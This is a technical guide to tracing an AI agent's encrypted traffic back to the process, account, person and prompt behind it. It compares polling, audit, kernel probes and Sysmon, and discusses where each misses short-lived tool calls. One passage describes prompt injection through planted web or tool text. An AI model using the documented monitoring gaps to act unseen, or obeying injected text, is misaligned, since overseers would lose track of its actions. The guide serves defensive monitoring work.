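# Tracing an AI agent's encrypted network traffic to the process and user behind it

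## What has to be linked: flow, process, account, person and instruction

Attributing network traffic means finding out which program opened a recorded connection, which account it ran under, which person it acted for and, if it was an AI agent, what text led it to open the connection. Security teams have done the first part for decades by joining records from the network to records from the machines on it. Agents make the rest harder because the same program, under the same account, can fetch a page its user asked for and, a minute later, one the user has never heard of.

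Zeek's *ssl.log*, a page in the manual of an open-source network monitor, shows what the monitor logged when a machine fetched a web page on 1 September 2020. The machine, at 192.168.4.142, connected from port 58802 to port 443 at 13.32.202.2. The connection lasted 0.13 seconds, and the machine sent 831 bytes and received 34,650. The remote address belonged to CloudFront, Amazon's content-delivery network, which serves many unrelated sites from shared addresses. Now suppose the machine is a developer's laptop with a coding agent on it, and someone on the security team has to work out what caused the connection. In the manual's example, the author had typed a command that ran curl, a small program for fetching web pages, but an agent running the same command would have left a network record of exactly the same form.

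### What the network sensor records

A connection's *five-tuple* consists of its two addresses, two ports and protocol (TCP here). A *flow* is the traffic between two endpoints that shares one five-tuple. Zeek passively monitors traffic and records every connection. It also logs details of protocols it can parse, such as name lookups and unencrypted web requests, and can be scripted for analyses that the standard logs don't cover. The connection log, which matters most here, shows "who is talking to whom, when, for how long", and over what protocol, according to Zeek's *conn.log*. "Who" means an IP address, and the log has no field for a process or an account.

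TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web and API traffic, hides the request and the reply from a network sensor, and version 1.3 also hides the server's certificate. In the manual's example, curl sent its name and version in a header that Zeek would have logged on an unencrypted connection but could not read on this one. The five-tuple, the timing and the byte counts stay visible. The server name (www.taosecurity.com in this case) is usually visible too, because the client sends it unencrypted in its opening message. The IETF's *RFC 9849 on TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (2026) announced a standard for encrypting that name. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues note in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* that an observer still learns which provider the client contacted, and may learn the site itself from an unencrypted name lookup. In a test in Zeek's manual that combined an earlier version of the idea with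 encrypted lookups, the log contained no server name.

Decrypting all the traffic would show what the program asked for and perhaps how it identified itself, but not its process number or account name. Those exist only on the laptop, and TCP packets don't carry them.

### What the host records

A *process* is a running program, which the operating system identifies by a number called the process ID, or pid. Each process normally has a parent that started it, so the running programs form a *process tree*. Each also runs under an *account*, the identity whose permissions decide what the process may do. To use the network, a process asks the operating system for a *socket*, the object through which it sends and receives a flow. *zeek-osquery* (Haas, Sommer and Fischer, 2020) identifies a socket by the pid and the file descriptor, a small integer the process uses to refer to the socket. It also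 attaches the flow's five-tuple, which appears in both the network record and the host record.

osquery is a program that presents this information as database tables. osquery's *Everything in SQL* lists the columns. The table `process_open_sockets` has the pid, the file descriptor, and the local and remote addresses and ports. The table `processes` has the pid, the command line, the parent and the account. For the laptop, the join looks like this:

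```sql
SELECT p.pid, p.name, p.cmdline, p.parent, p.uid, p.euid
FROM process_open_sockets AS s
JOIN processes AS p ON p.pid = s.pid
WHERE s.protocol = 6              -- TCP
  AND s.local_address = '192.168.4.142' AND s.local_port = 58802
  AND s.remote_address = '13.32.202.2'  AND s.remote_port = 443;
```

With luck, the query returns one row containing curl, its parent and its account. The `uid` column holds the account that owns the process, and `euid` holds the account whose permissions currently apply. They differ when, for example, an ordinary user's program runs with an administrator's permissions. Zeek's logs also have a `uid` field, but it identifies the connection, not a user.

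The query finds only sockets that are open when it runs, and this one was open for about an eighth of a second, so catching it takes luck. To avoid this problem, an early Zeek design note proposed having osquery send an event whenever a process started or a socket opened. Each process event would include the pid, the parent's pid and the account number, and each socket event would include the port and the pid. Haas and colleagues later built and measured a working version.

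### What an agent adds

An *agent* is software in which a language model, in a loop, chooses actions and tools carry them out. Each requested action is a *tool call*. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes one pass through the loop. First, an event arrives, such as a message from a user, a call from another web service or a timer going off. The runtime, the ordinary program wrapped around the model, gathers the session's context, assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns a structured response. The runtime extracts the tool calls from this response, executes them and sends the results back to the model for the next step.

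Suppose the developer asks the agent to check whether a website is up, and the model runs at a remote provider. The runtime sends the prompt to the provider over one flow, and the agent's own process holds that flow's socket. The model replies with a tool call to run curl. The runtime starts a shell, the shell starts curl, and curl opens the flow to CloudFront. Someone who walks up the host's process tree from curl will reach the shell and then the agent.

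The same request can leave quite different traces. An agent that makes web requests inside its own process starts no child at all, and the flow to CloudFront then belongs to the same process as the flow to the model provider. Or the tool may sit in a separate program that speaks the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Under the local arrangement that the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines, the agent launches the MCP server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over its standard input and output. That hop makes no network traffic. The sensor sees only the connection that the MCP server goes on to open, and the host record may name the process as plain `python`. (The specification lets implementers carry the same messages over TCP, in which case there would be a flow between the two.)

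Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector for agents on Windows machines. Their paper, *Detecting Shadow AI*, describes a running agent as often being a whole process tree: the main program, its MCP servers, and the shells and browsers that these drive. It also argues that the tree's shape alone cannot distinguish an agent from the same program talking to a non-AI service. The paper quotes a warning from the protocol's documentation that a local MCP server "runs with your user account permissions". This complicates attribution to an account, because however the agent fetched the page, the account column will normally show the developer's account, just as it would if the developer had typed the command by hand.

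### The chain of links

To get from the sensor's record to a cause, an investigator has to link the network flow to a process. From the process, one path leads through the account to a person, and another leads to the instruction, which is the prompt or other text that led the model to request the action.

| Link | The question on the laptop | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Flow to socket | Which socket joined local port 58802 to port 443 at 13.32.202.2? | The kernel's socket table |
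| Socket to process | Which process held that socket? | The kernel's list of each process's open descriptors |
| Process to account | Under which account did that process run? | The credentials that the kernel stores with the process |
| Account to person | Who was using that account, or had set the job running? | Login records, staff and device lists, the people themselves |
| Process to instruction | What text led the model to ask for this page? | The agent's own log of messages, if it kept one |

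Someone who says only that they have "attributed" a connection could mean any of these, so it helps to ask which. A team that has matched flows to processes accurately may still have no evidence about instructions.

The operating system's state links a flow to a socket, the socket to a process, and the process to an account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, needs these links for its own work. It uses a table that maps addresses and ports to sockets to deliver returning packets, and it uses the account stored with each process to determine which files that process may open. All three links were therefore in the laptop's memory while curl was running and connected. A host record is a copy of some of them, but it may be made too late or leave out a field. More than one process can also hold the same socket, because a process can pass an open socket to its child. These problems can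 make the links hard to recover, but the links did exist at a definite time and place.

The kernel does not record which person is using an account. An account is a named set of permissions, and the kernel applies them in the same way if two colleagues share the account or a thief logs in with a stolen password. Agents make the person harder to identify because they can act under a developer's account while the developer is away. If a timer started the agent, there may have been nobody at the keyboard, and the only person to find may be whoever set up the timer weeks earlier.

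The link from process to instruction fails for a different reason. With conventional software, knowing the program partly explains its traffic. A mail client, for example, contacts mail servers because its programmers wrote it to. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, attributes the difference to the source of the intent. A user states the intent in ordinary language and the model interprets it while the program runs, so the agent's code doesn't show what it will do. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gives the example of a request to "investigate the failed deployment", which may lead to file reads, new processes, network connections, the use of credentials and changes to configuration. At the operating system level, these appear only as system calls (requests from a program to the kernel) and access to resources, without the purpose that connected them.

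Prompt injection is a worse case, in which an attacker plants text in something a tool will return, such as a web page, and the model treats it as an instruction. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that text planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and violates no system-call policy. On the laptop, curl could run with the same arguments, parent process and account whether the request came from the developer or from a comment in a downloaded file. Each of these three papers introduces new software to close the gap, so they may overstate its size. Even so, system calls have no field that records the reason for them.

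The missing evidence is often in the agent's message stream. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, this stream typically contains the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the model's visible output. The runtime holds the stream, not the kernel, so a collector that reads only operating system tables will miss it. Even a complete stream shows the order of texts and tool calls but doesn't prove which text caused the model to act.

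### Two early attempts

Linking accounts to persons was a problem long before agents. Snapp's *DIDS distributed intrusion detection system* describes a prototype that monitored individual hosts and the local network and sent its findings to a central "Director" for analysis. One problem was following a user from machine to machine, "possibly with a new user-id on each computer". In *DIDS demo 1991*, Todd Heberlein, a co-author of the project's 1991 paper, recounts a demonstration on 20 September 1991. The system gave the user a network identifier, or NID. If the user switched to another account with the `su` command, or logged in to another machine under a different name, an expert system on the Director assigned the new activity to the same NID. This let the system count a suspicious string in a network connection and odd browsing on a host against the same user.

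The abstract reports "quite favorable results" on this problem but gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how well the tracking worked. An NID linked a user's accounts to one another but did not establish whether the person using them owned the first account. An agent that uses a developer's key to log in to a build server and runs commands there under a service account would produce the same kind of trail.

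*Identification Protocol* (St. Johns, 1993), also known as RFC 1413 or "ident", standardised a much simpler method, which is to ask the host. The host runs a small server on TCP port 113. A machine at the other end of a connection sends the connection's two port numbers to this server and receives an account name or an error. If the laptop offered this service, CloudFront could send `58802, 443` and might get back `58802, 443 : USERID : UNIX : dev`. The laptop's port comes first because the query describes the connection from the laptop's side. Haas and colleagues make the same reversal when they match a flow to a socket at its receiving end.

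The reply gives the account but not the process, so it could not distinguish curl from a browser. A sensor in the middle of the network could not use the protocol either, because a machine can ask only about its own connections. The protocol takes the two addresses from the connection that carries the query. It also distinguishes two reasons for a missing answer. `NO-USER` means the connection is not in use or has no identifiable owner, while `HIDDEN-USER` means the host could identify the user but withheld the answer at the user's request. St. Johns compared the service to caller ID on telephones and thought many of the same privacy arguments applied.

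The Identification Protocol was earlier called the Authentication Server Protocol, and St. Johns says the new name better describes what it does. Its answer is "at most as trustworthy as the host providing it", or as the organisation that runs the host. On a PC in an open lab, a user could make the service return any name, and a compromised machine could return a false one. St. Johns therefore strongly discouraged using the answers for anything except auditing, and especially for access control. The same caution applies to osquery's tables, because they come from the machine under investigation and anyone with full control of it can falsify them.

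## Choosing host records that catch short-lived tool calls

To trace the connection from port 58802 to curl, the security team needs a host record made while curl was running. A collector can use *polling*, which reads the kernel's tables at intervals and saves the results, or *event recording*, in which the kernel reports each program start and connection as it happens. Polling captures nearly every field an investigator wants but misses anything that opened and closed between polls. Event recording misses much less, but each record contains only the data available at the point in the kernel where the event is recorded. For Linux's audit system, that data doesn't include the local port.

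The choice of host record matters more when sockets close quickly. An agent's connection to its model provider may last for minutes, so almost any method will find it. Its tools can open much shorter connections, such as curl's, which lasted 0.13 seconds.

### Polling and the odds of a miss

On Linux, a collector polls by reading `/proc`, a directory where the kernel exposes its current state as files. One file lists each TCP socket's local and remote addresses and ports, along with an identifying number. Each process has a subdirectory listing its open descriptors, and the collector finds a socket's owner by looking for the same number there. osquery returns the result in the `process_open_sockets` table, which can be joined to `processes` only while the process is still running.

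Any user can read the list of sockets, but only root can normally read the descriptors of other users' processes. A collector without root therefore sees the addresses for other users' sockets but can't match them to processes. Windows has a similar limit. Canale and Soulis could not inspect other accounts' processes until they ran their detector as an administrator.

Suppose a socket stays open for *d* seconds and the collector polls every *T* seconds, on a schedule unrelated to the socket's. The wait from the socket's opening to the next poll is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and *T*. The poll sees the socket if the wait is shorter than *d*, so

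P(seen) = min(1, *d*/*T*).

A poll every 10 seconds has a 4% chance (0.4/10) of catching a fetch that holds its socket for 0.4 seconds. For the 0.13-second connection on the laptop, the chance is 1.3% with the same poll and about 1 in 28,000 with an hourly one. Ten seconds is a realistic interval. *Bro-Osquery*, Haas's slides on an early version of the Zeek and osquery pairing, shows an example schedule with queries every 10 and every 60 seconds.

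If the agent makes twenty such fetches, the poll will see 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 of them on average, however they are spaced. The chance of seeing *any* of them depends a lot on the spacing:

| How the twenty fetches run | Chance of seeing at least one | Number seen when the poll hits |
|---|---|---|
| All at the same moment | 4% | 20 |
| At unrelated times, far apart | 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% | Usually 1 or 2 |
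| One straight after another, over 8 seconds | 80% | 1 |

So an investigator may well have twenty flows in Zeek's log and a single host record. Assigning the other nineteen flows to the same process may be correct, but it is an inference from similar traffic, and the case file should distinguish it from an attribution that a record supports. In the far-apart case there is also a 44% chance of no host record at all. Nothing in osquery's output will mark the gap, so an investigator will discover it only by looking up the flows from Zeek and finding no matching row.

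Faster polling catches more short-lived sockets, but the collector has to poll at least every 0.4 seconds to be sure of seeing one that lasts 0.4 seconds. A full scan by Canale and Soulis's detector used a median of 406 milliseconds of processor time, so running it that often would keep one processor core fully busy. Reading just the TCP table took 2.2 milliseconds on the same machine. A small program that reads only that table several times a second is therefore feasible, but it may catch a socket whose process exits before its command line can be read.

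### How long tool calls last

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 430,000 tool calls from 43 developers' everyday use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In Claude Code, 70% of calls finished in under a second, and in Codex, 88% finished in under ten seconds.

Calls of more than a minute made up only 4.9% of the Claude calls but 92% of the time spent in tools, while calls of under a second made up less than 1% of that time. A poll that lands while a tool is running will therefore nearly always catch a long call, such as a build or a test run. A team that relied only on polled records would mostly see this small minority of calls and might conclude that its agents seldom make short ones.

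*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software engineering tasks inside containers. Bash commands averaged 4 to 6 seconds, calls that handed work to a sub-agent about 18 seconds, and file reads and edits less than half a second. In TraceLab, by contrast, the median Bash call took less than a second. A few very slow commands could pull the mean that far above the median, and the workloads also differed, as AgentCgroup used benchmark tasks and TraceLab covered daily use.

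None of these durations is a valid value for *d* in the formula, because neither study measured sockets. Zheng and colleagues timed each call from the model's request to the return of the result, so their figures include the time the runtime took to dispatch the call and collect the output. Zhu and colleagues likewise derived the Claude durations from call and return timestamps. They could check the effect of this in Codex logs, where calls to the main command tool took 97.8 hours from end to end but Codex reported only 33.8 of those hours as execution. Zhu and colleagues suspect that some of the longest gaps come partly from waiting for a person or a program to approve the command. Even during execution, a program such as curl has to start up and look up a name before it opens its TCP connection.

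A socket can also outlast the tool call that opened it. In Codex, the model often uses a separate tool, `write_stdin`, to wait for an earlier command to finish. A large download might therefore keep its socket open long after the call that started it has returned.

Many short calls never use the network. Bash, Read and Edit made up more than 80% of Claude's calls in TraceLab, and Read and Edit work on files. The public version of the trace leaves out the text of commands and results, so nobody can use it to count the Bash calls that opened a connection. In Zheng and colleagues' tasks, running tests took the largest share of Bash time (73.3% with one model and 44.5% with the other). Installing packages, which usually means downloading them, took about 10%.

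The tool-call durations are a good reason to distrust slow polling, but they do not give its miss rate. A team can estimate that from its own traffic, because Zeek logs the duration of every connection. It can average min(1, *d*/*T*) over the flows from machines that run agents, where *d* is each flow's duration, to get the expected share of flows that a poll every *T* seconds would see. This average will be slightly too low where a program keeps a socket open after the last packet, but it is based on network connections, which tool-call logs do not measure.

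Rerunning the agent is a poor way to recover what the poll missed. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced different code changes each time. A rerun might fetch different pages or no pages at all.

### Checking the arithmetic against a real detector

Agent Detector, the Windows program that Canale and Soulis built, polls processes, connections and other local traces once an hour. They tested it on agents that were present only briefly.

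One test used a Python agent that ran for five seconds. Agent Detector and the three simpler detectors all missed it because the test deliberately ran the scan after the agent had exited. The test therefore shows what a late scan finds, but not how often scans are late. By the formula, an hourly scan would catch a five-second agent one time in 720. With administrator rights, Agent Detector could still read Windows' history of executed programs, but that history showed only that `python.exe` had run.

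Another agent called Anthropic's API every 10 seconds, closed the connection after 5, and started one short-lived shell per call. Canale and Soulis ran it for about seven minutes and scanned it 40 times at random intervals. The connection was open half the time, so about half the scans should have found it open. The agent had a connection open at 18 of the 40 scans (45%), a difference from the expected half that chance could easily explain. Agent Detector reported the agent at 15 scans (38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 54%).

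Canale and Soulis do not break down the three scans in which the detector failed to report a connected agent. They suspect that in a related test, where connections closed soon after each call, some closed between the check for a connection and the scan. Such a race is hard to avoid because a scan takes a median of 154 milliseconds and the sockets keep changing during it.

The detector also has a stronger finding that requires the connection and one of the agent's shells to be present in the same scan, which happened in only 4 of the 40 scans. Reconstructing a process tree from polls is likely to have the same problem, because every process in the chain must be running at the time of the poll.

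The formula assumes that the two schedules are unrelated, but this was not true in the main test runs, where the scans and the agent's calls each came at almost the same times in every run. Agent Detector found the intermittent agent in three of five runs as an ordinary user and in none of five as an administrator. The difference came from timing rather than privilege. Over fifteen runs, the detector succeeded whenever its third scan began less than about 26 seconds after the start and failed otherwise, because the agent closed its connection at about that time.

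The same thing could happen on a real network if a timer started an agent every hour and a scan also ran every hour. The scan might catch the agent every time or never. Adding a random delay to each scan prevents this but doesn't raise the average chance of catching the agent. All of these results come from synthetic agents on one workstation, so they are better evidence for the arithmetic than for any particular miss rate.

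### Linux audit: every call, half an address

Linux's audit system produces a record whenever a process makes a system call on a chosen list, even if the call lasts only a millisecond. When osquery uses the audit system, it adds rows to the `process_events` table for `execve` and `execveat`, the calls that load a new program, and to the `socket_events` table for `connect` and `bind`.

In a sample record from osquery's documentation, `/usr/bin/curl`, with pid 30220, has connected to port 80 at 172.217.164.110, but the local address is empty and the local port is 0. Audit copies what the program passes to `connect`, which is a descriptor and the remote address. The kernel normally picks the local port while it handles the call, so the port is missing from the record. Haas and colleagues report that combining several socket-related calls does not recover it. A `bind` record has the local address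 and port but not the remote ones.

On the laptop, audit would have recorded that curl connected to 13.32.202.2 on port 443, and when. If that was the only connection to CloudFront at the time, the record is enough to match curl to the flow. If the agent had started four copies of curl at once against the same address, the team would have four pids and four flows and no sure way to pair them. The timestamps in the sample are in whole seconds, so they would not help much.

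The socket event table can miss sockets, although *Process_Open_Sockets v/s Socket_Events*, a support page from the security vendor Uptycs, says it will not. A program can send UDP packets without calling `connect`, and a child process that inherits an open socket doesn't need to call it again. Connections opened before the collector started also leave no event, and the kernel may drop records under heavy load.

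Some gaps come from settings. When a program uses a non-blocking socket, which lets it keep working while the connection forms, osquery gives the connection the status `in_progress` because the outcome isn't known yet. Network software often uses these sockets, so a query that keeps only rows marked `succeeded` may discard the connections the team wants. Peter (2021), a user in osquery's public chat, found that some connections on a lightly loaded machine had no row in `socket_events` even though the audit rule for `connect` was in place. The handling of non-blocking sockets is one of the first things to check in such a case.

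A socket record can also lack a matching process record. Haas notes in the slides that `process_events` contained only `execve` calls. If a program copies itself with `fork` or `clone` and the copy opens a connection without loading a new program, the copy's pid appears in `socket_events` but not in `process_events`. An agent runtime that fetches pages in a forked worker would produce this gap.

osquery turns none of this on by default, and turning on process events doesn't turn on socket events. The relevant settings are:

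```text
--disable_events=false
--disable_audit=false
--audit_allow_config=true
--audit_allow_process_events=true
--audit_allow_sockets=true
```

The schedule must also contain queries on both tables. osquery needs root for this, and it conflicts with `auditd`, the standard Linux program for collecting audit records, because both need the same kernel channel. An organisation that must run `auditd` for compliance will probably need a different source.

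Haas and colleagues combined audit with polling, using audit to catch short-lived objects and polling to fill in the fields audit missed. Polling also let them remove dead entries, since a process that crashes makes no closing call for audit to record. The combination covers more than either method alone, but it cannot fill in missing fields for a socket that closed before the next poll, so the local port for curl on the laptop would still be missing.

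Their trial on eleven office machines gives a rough idea of how much audit records add. With audit records, they attributed 96% of TCP connections to processes and users. For UDP, they had only socket data collected at intervals, and they attributed about 50%. The type of traffic also differed, since 89% of the UDP flows were name lookups, which finish very quickly. However, polling should do badly on short-lived sockets like these.

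### Probes inside the kernel

A recorder that uses eBPF to attach deeper in the kernel can get the local port. eBPF is a Linux facility for running small, checked programs inside the kernel. These programs can attach to many points, including the entry to a system call and the functions that build and send packets, and the attachment point determines which fields they can read. At the entry to `connect`, a program gets the same arguments as audit. Further along, it can read the kernel's own record of the socket, which includes the local port that the kernel assigned.

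Auditbeat, a collector from the software company Elastic, has a socket monitor that places kernel probes in the TCP/IP code and reports each flow with its process, user, and byte and packet counts. It uses the kernel's tracing system, though eBPF programs can attach to the same kind of probe. Because it doesn't poll, it catches short connections. Elastic's *System socket dataset* gives an example in which curl fetches a page on a Debian machine. The flow ended about 0.1 seconds after the process began, and the record still has the process ID and full command line. A poll every 10 seconds would have had about a 1% chance of catching this flow.

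Elastic's monitor runs only on x86 Linux machines. It also doesn't cover traffic that its host machine forwards for something else, which matters when tools run in a sandbox with its own network.

osquery has its own eBPF tables, `bpf_process_events` and `bpf_socket_events`, for kernel 4.18 and later. A single setting, `--enable_bpf_events=true`, turns on both, along with `--disable_events=false`. The code is still under maintenance: the change log in osquery (2026) includes a fix to it on 2 December. These tables follow system calls, so a team should make a few test connections and check that the local port appears before it relies on them.

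Loading such probes normally requires root or equivalent kernel privileges. With that access, they can also read text before TLS encrypts it, so installing them is a bigger decision than it would be if they could read only socket fields.

Event recording can lose the details of a short-lived process, as polling does, if the probe captures only the pid. The collector then has to look up the command line or container in `/proc`, and the process may have exited by that time. The resulting record shows that something connected but lacks those details. In osquery's public chat, zwass (2022) passed on another developer's remark that this kind of lookup does not work for events when the process or container is short-lived. The remedy is to copy the details when the event occurs, or to record program starts as well and join the two sets of records.

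### Windows and macOS

On Windows, osquery can record program starts in the table `process_etw_events`, which draws on the system's own event tracing, but it has no event table for sockets and can only poll them. Sysmon fills the gap. It is Microsoft's system monitor, a service with a driver that, according to Microsoft, starts early in the boot. Installing it used to be a separate step, but Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* now describes it as built into Windows. Its events carry numbers, and these three matter most here:

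| Sysmon event | What it records | Useful fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1, process create | A program starts | Full command line, parent process, file hashes, process GUID |
| 3, network connect | A process makes or accepts a connection | Both addresses and ports, protocol, program path, user, pid, process GUID |
| 22, DNS query | A process looks up a name | Name, status, results, program path, user, pid, process GUID |

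EventSentry's *Event ID 3* lists the source port among the event's fields, so a Sysmon record of a short connection has the full five-tuple, which Linux audit lacks. The record doesn't include the command line or parent process, but the investigator can find both in event 1. The two events share a *process GUID*, which Sysmon makes unique to each process. The GUID is safer than the pid for matching them, because Windows reuses the pids of dead processes.

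Detection Wiki's *Event ID 22* lists the same GUID in the name lookup record, so even without event 3, an investigator could learn that curl looked up www.taosecurity.com and when. That makes curl a good candidate for having opened the flow that followed, but does not prove it did.

Windows leaves event 3 off by default because of the volume it produces. A machine in that state logs plenty of events 1 and 22 but no event 3, so the gap is easy to spot. Microsoft advises turning event 3 on selectively, which is awkward with agents. A rule that covers only the agent's own executable would record its calls to the model provider but miss connections made by curl, git, Python and any other programs its tools start. Event 3 has no parent field, so a rule on that event cannot match every descendant of the agent. Administrators can either list the likely tools by name and accept gaps, or record all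 connections on machines that run agents and pay for the storage.

On a Mac, osquery can record socket events only on macOS 10.15 and older, through an audit system that Apple has since deprecated. On newer versions, it records program starts in `es_process_events`, which relies on Apple's EndpointSecurity framework, but it lists no matching table for sockets. This is a serious gap because many developers use Macs. For curl on a current Mac, the team would have a record of the process start but would see its socket only if a poll happened to run while the socket was open. If the command line contains the address that the agent asked for, someone could compare it with the server name and time in Zeek's log, which would give a plausible match but no socket record to confirm it.

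osquery needs a macOS permission called Full Disk Access to fill `es_process_events`. Without it, osquery runs normally but the table stays empty, and a warning appears only in verbose mode. osquery inherits Terminal's permission when someone starts it there by hand, but not when it runs as a background service. A manual test can therefore succeed on a laptop where the service records nothing.

### Which source to use

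| Source | What it holds for a 0.13-second connection | Main gaps | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling, any system | Usually nothing; if the poll hits, the full five-tuple and pid | Whatever opens and closes between polls | Root or administrator to see other accounts' processes |
| Linux audit | Pid, program, remote address and port | Local address and port; UDP sent without `connect` | Root, with `auditd` off |
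| Linux kernel probes in the TCP/IP code | Full five-tuple, process, user, byte counts | Forwarded traffic; support varies by kernel and processor | Root or equivalent |
| Windows Sysmon, events 1, 3 and 22 | Full five-tuple, process, user, name looked up | Event 3 while it is off or its filter is too narrow | Administrator |
| macOS EndpointSecurity through osquery | The program start | All socket data | Root, plus Full Disk Access |

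On a Linux machine that runs agents, kernel probes that capture the local port are the best choice. Audit is a reasonable second choice where several tools rarely contact the same address at once. On Windows, the choice is Sysmon with event 3 enabled. A Mac needs both program-start events and frequent polling, and even then many flows will probably lack a socket record.

Polling is worth keeping alongside any event source because the agent may have opened its connection to the model provider before the collector started. In that case, only a poll will show which process holds the connection. For the same reason, Haas and colleagues took a snapshot of each host before they began to follow its events.

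A team can check its setup in a few minutes by having an agent run a short fetch on a test machine and looking for the matching record, including the local port. The agent should run under the same account and background service that the team will use in practice, so that the test can reveal the macOS permission problem. On osquery, the `osquery_events` table counts the events from each source, and a count that stays at zero after the fetch suggests a configuration problem. If polling is the only source, a single fetch is weak evidence, whether or not a record appears. With a 10-second interval and 0.4-second fetches, a team needs about 75 well-separated attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

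## Matching host records to network flows

After the laptop records curl's socket and Zeek logs the connection, the team has to pair the two entries. This is a simple lookup if both contain the full five-tuple. It is harder if the host record lacks a field or remains after its socket has closed, or if the address has passed to another machine. Haas and colleagues built zeek-osquery, which pairs the entries automatically, and measured how often it finds one process, several or none.

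### The procedure

Haas and colleagues call the machine that opens a connection the *originator* and the machine that accepts it the *responder*. For each flow, zeek-osquery takes three steps:

1. It looks up the flow's two addresses in a list of monitored hosts, which may identify the originator, the responder or both.
2. On the originator, it finds the sockets whose remote address and port equal the flow's destination.
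3. It keeps only those whose local address and port equal the flow's source, if the records contain these fields.

On the responder, the tuple has to be reversed, because "local" there means the flow's destination. Suppose the agent logs in from the laptop to a build server at 192.168.4.20 over SSH, a protocol for remote logins:

| Endpoint | In Zeek's flow | In the laptop's socket record | In the build server's socket record |
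|---|---|---|---|
| 192.168.4.142, port 40112 | Source | Local | Remote |
| 192.168.4.20, port 22 | Destination | Remote | Local |

A join that compares source with local on both machines will work on the laptop but find no matches on the server. Missing host data looks the same, so this mistake is worth checking for when a server accepts many connections but never produces a match. For curl's connection to CloudFront, the team can match only the laptop's end because it has no records from Amazon's machines.

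The 2017 prototype in Haas's slides used a simpler match. When Zeek detected a new flow, it queried the host for the process that had a socket with that protocol and local port. This is often enough for a client, but all the connections a web server accepts have the same local port.

### Removing old records

To avoid matching a flow to a socket that closed before the flow began, zeek-osquery keeps a table, which Haas and colleagues call its *state*, of the processes and sockets that currently exist on each host. Audit events and polls both feed this table on Linux, but only polls do on Windows and macOS.

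osquery's audit tables report only new processes and sockets, so zeek-osquery regularly queries each host to check which recorded pids and sockets still exist, then deletes its records of the rest.

The interval between these checks matters most when the records lack a local port. Suppose other processes on the laptop connect to the same address and port at random times, on average *λ* times a second, and each record stays in the table for *w* seconds. On average, *λw* other records then match a given flow, and the chance that none does is e^(−*λw*). If there is one such connection every ten seconds on average, and records disappear when the socket closes after 0.13 seconds, about 99% of flows have no other matching record. If records stay for a minute, that falls to about 1 flow in 400.

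Deleting records too soon causes the opposite problem, because Zeek logs a connection after it ends, and by then the socket may be gone from the table. A team working from stored logs can avoid both problems by giving each socket record start and end times instead of deleting it. A flow then matches only if it began between those times.

### Three connections to one address

Now suppose that the agent starts two copies of curl to fetch two pages from 13.32.202.2. In the same second, the developer's browser opens a connection to the same address. Zeek logs three flows to port 443, from local ports 58802, 58804 and 58806. The host records look like this:

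| Program | Pid | Parent | Remote address and port | Local port, from audit | Local port, from a kernel probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 7101 | The agent's shell | 13.32.202.2, 443 | 0 | 58802 |
| Browser | 3055 | The desktop | 13.32.202.2, 443 | 0 | 58806 |
| curl | 7102 | The agent's shell | 13.32.202.2, 443 | 0 | 58804 |

With only the audit records, step 2 finds all three sockets for each flow, and step 3 can't eliminate any because the local port is missing. Each flow therefore has three candidate processes, and there are six ways to pair the flows with the processes. Haas and colleagues call this a *vague* match and list all the candidates. The host is still certain, and so is the account, because all three processes run as the developer. If two laptops connected to the same site at the same moment, step 1 would tell them apart.

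With the kernel probe's records, each flow matches exactly one socket by local port, and the flow from port 58806 belongs to the browser.

A single extra record can also help a lot. If the browser's connection stays open long enough for a poll to record port 58806, only two flows and two copies of curl remain to be matched. The team can't tell which curl opened which flow, but the agent started both, so the team can attribute both flows to the agent's process tree. This reasoning requires complete records. If a local firewall had blocked one curl while an unrecorded program got through, the number of flows would still match the number of records, and the team would wrongly attribute that program's flow to the agent.

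The encrypted traffic may also help identify the program, because a program's opening TLS message lists the options it supports, and different programs send different lists. *Accurate TLS Fingerprinting using Destination Context and Knowledge Bases* (2020) describes a system that identifies processes from this fingerprint and the destination. The system learned which processes went with which fingerprints by joining host and network data from more than 50 million sessions a day. Its F₁ score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.99. Such a system could probably distinguish curl from the browser here, but it could not distinguish the two copies of curl, or the agent's curl from one that the developer ran by hand.

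Some flows contain even less identifying information. In *SoK*, Huang and Yang (2026) audited public datasets of encrypted traffic and found a group of connections, from 321 phone applications, in which each connection consisted of six control packets and no data. The connections were identical once addresses, ports and similar fields were masked, so only the dataset's host records could identify the application behind each one.

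### Clocks and reused numbers

Zeek timestamps flows using the sensor's clock, while the host record uses the laptop's. If the laptop's clock is two seconds slow, curl's socket will appear to have closed almost two seconds before the flow began, and a strict comparison of times will reject the correct record.

The team can allow a few seconds' difference in either direction. This causes few false matches if the records contain the full five-tuple, since the same local port rarely connects to the same destination twice within seconds. With audit records, the allowance also admits any other connections to that address and port within those seconds, so it has the same effect as a larger *w*.

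Measuring the clock difference is better. For each flow that matches exactly one socket on all five fields, the team can subtract the host's time from Zeek's. If the results cluster around two seconds, it can add two seconds to all of that host's records and return to a narrow window. Widely scattered results suggest that something is stamping the records late, in which case a wide window is hard to avoid.

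Operating systems also reuse process IDs (pids). Linux assigns pids in ascending order and starts again when it reaches a limit, which an agent that runs large builds may reach quickly. If the team joins sockets to processes by pid alone, it may attribute a connection made this morning to a program that started this afternoon. The join should include the process's start time, or the process GUID if the records come from Sysmon.

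File descriptors are reused much faster, because Unix systems normally give a new socket the lowest free number. A Python program that fetches ten pages in turn may use descriptor 5 for all of them. Haas and colleagues identify a socket by its pid and descriptor. If the record of the first fetch is still in the table, a check on those two numbers alone will find a live socket and keep the old record, even though it describes a different socket. Comparing the addresses and ports as well would usually catch the change.

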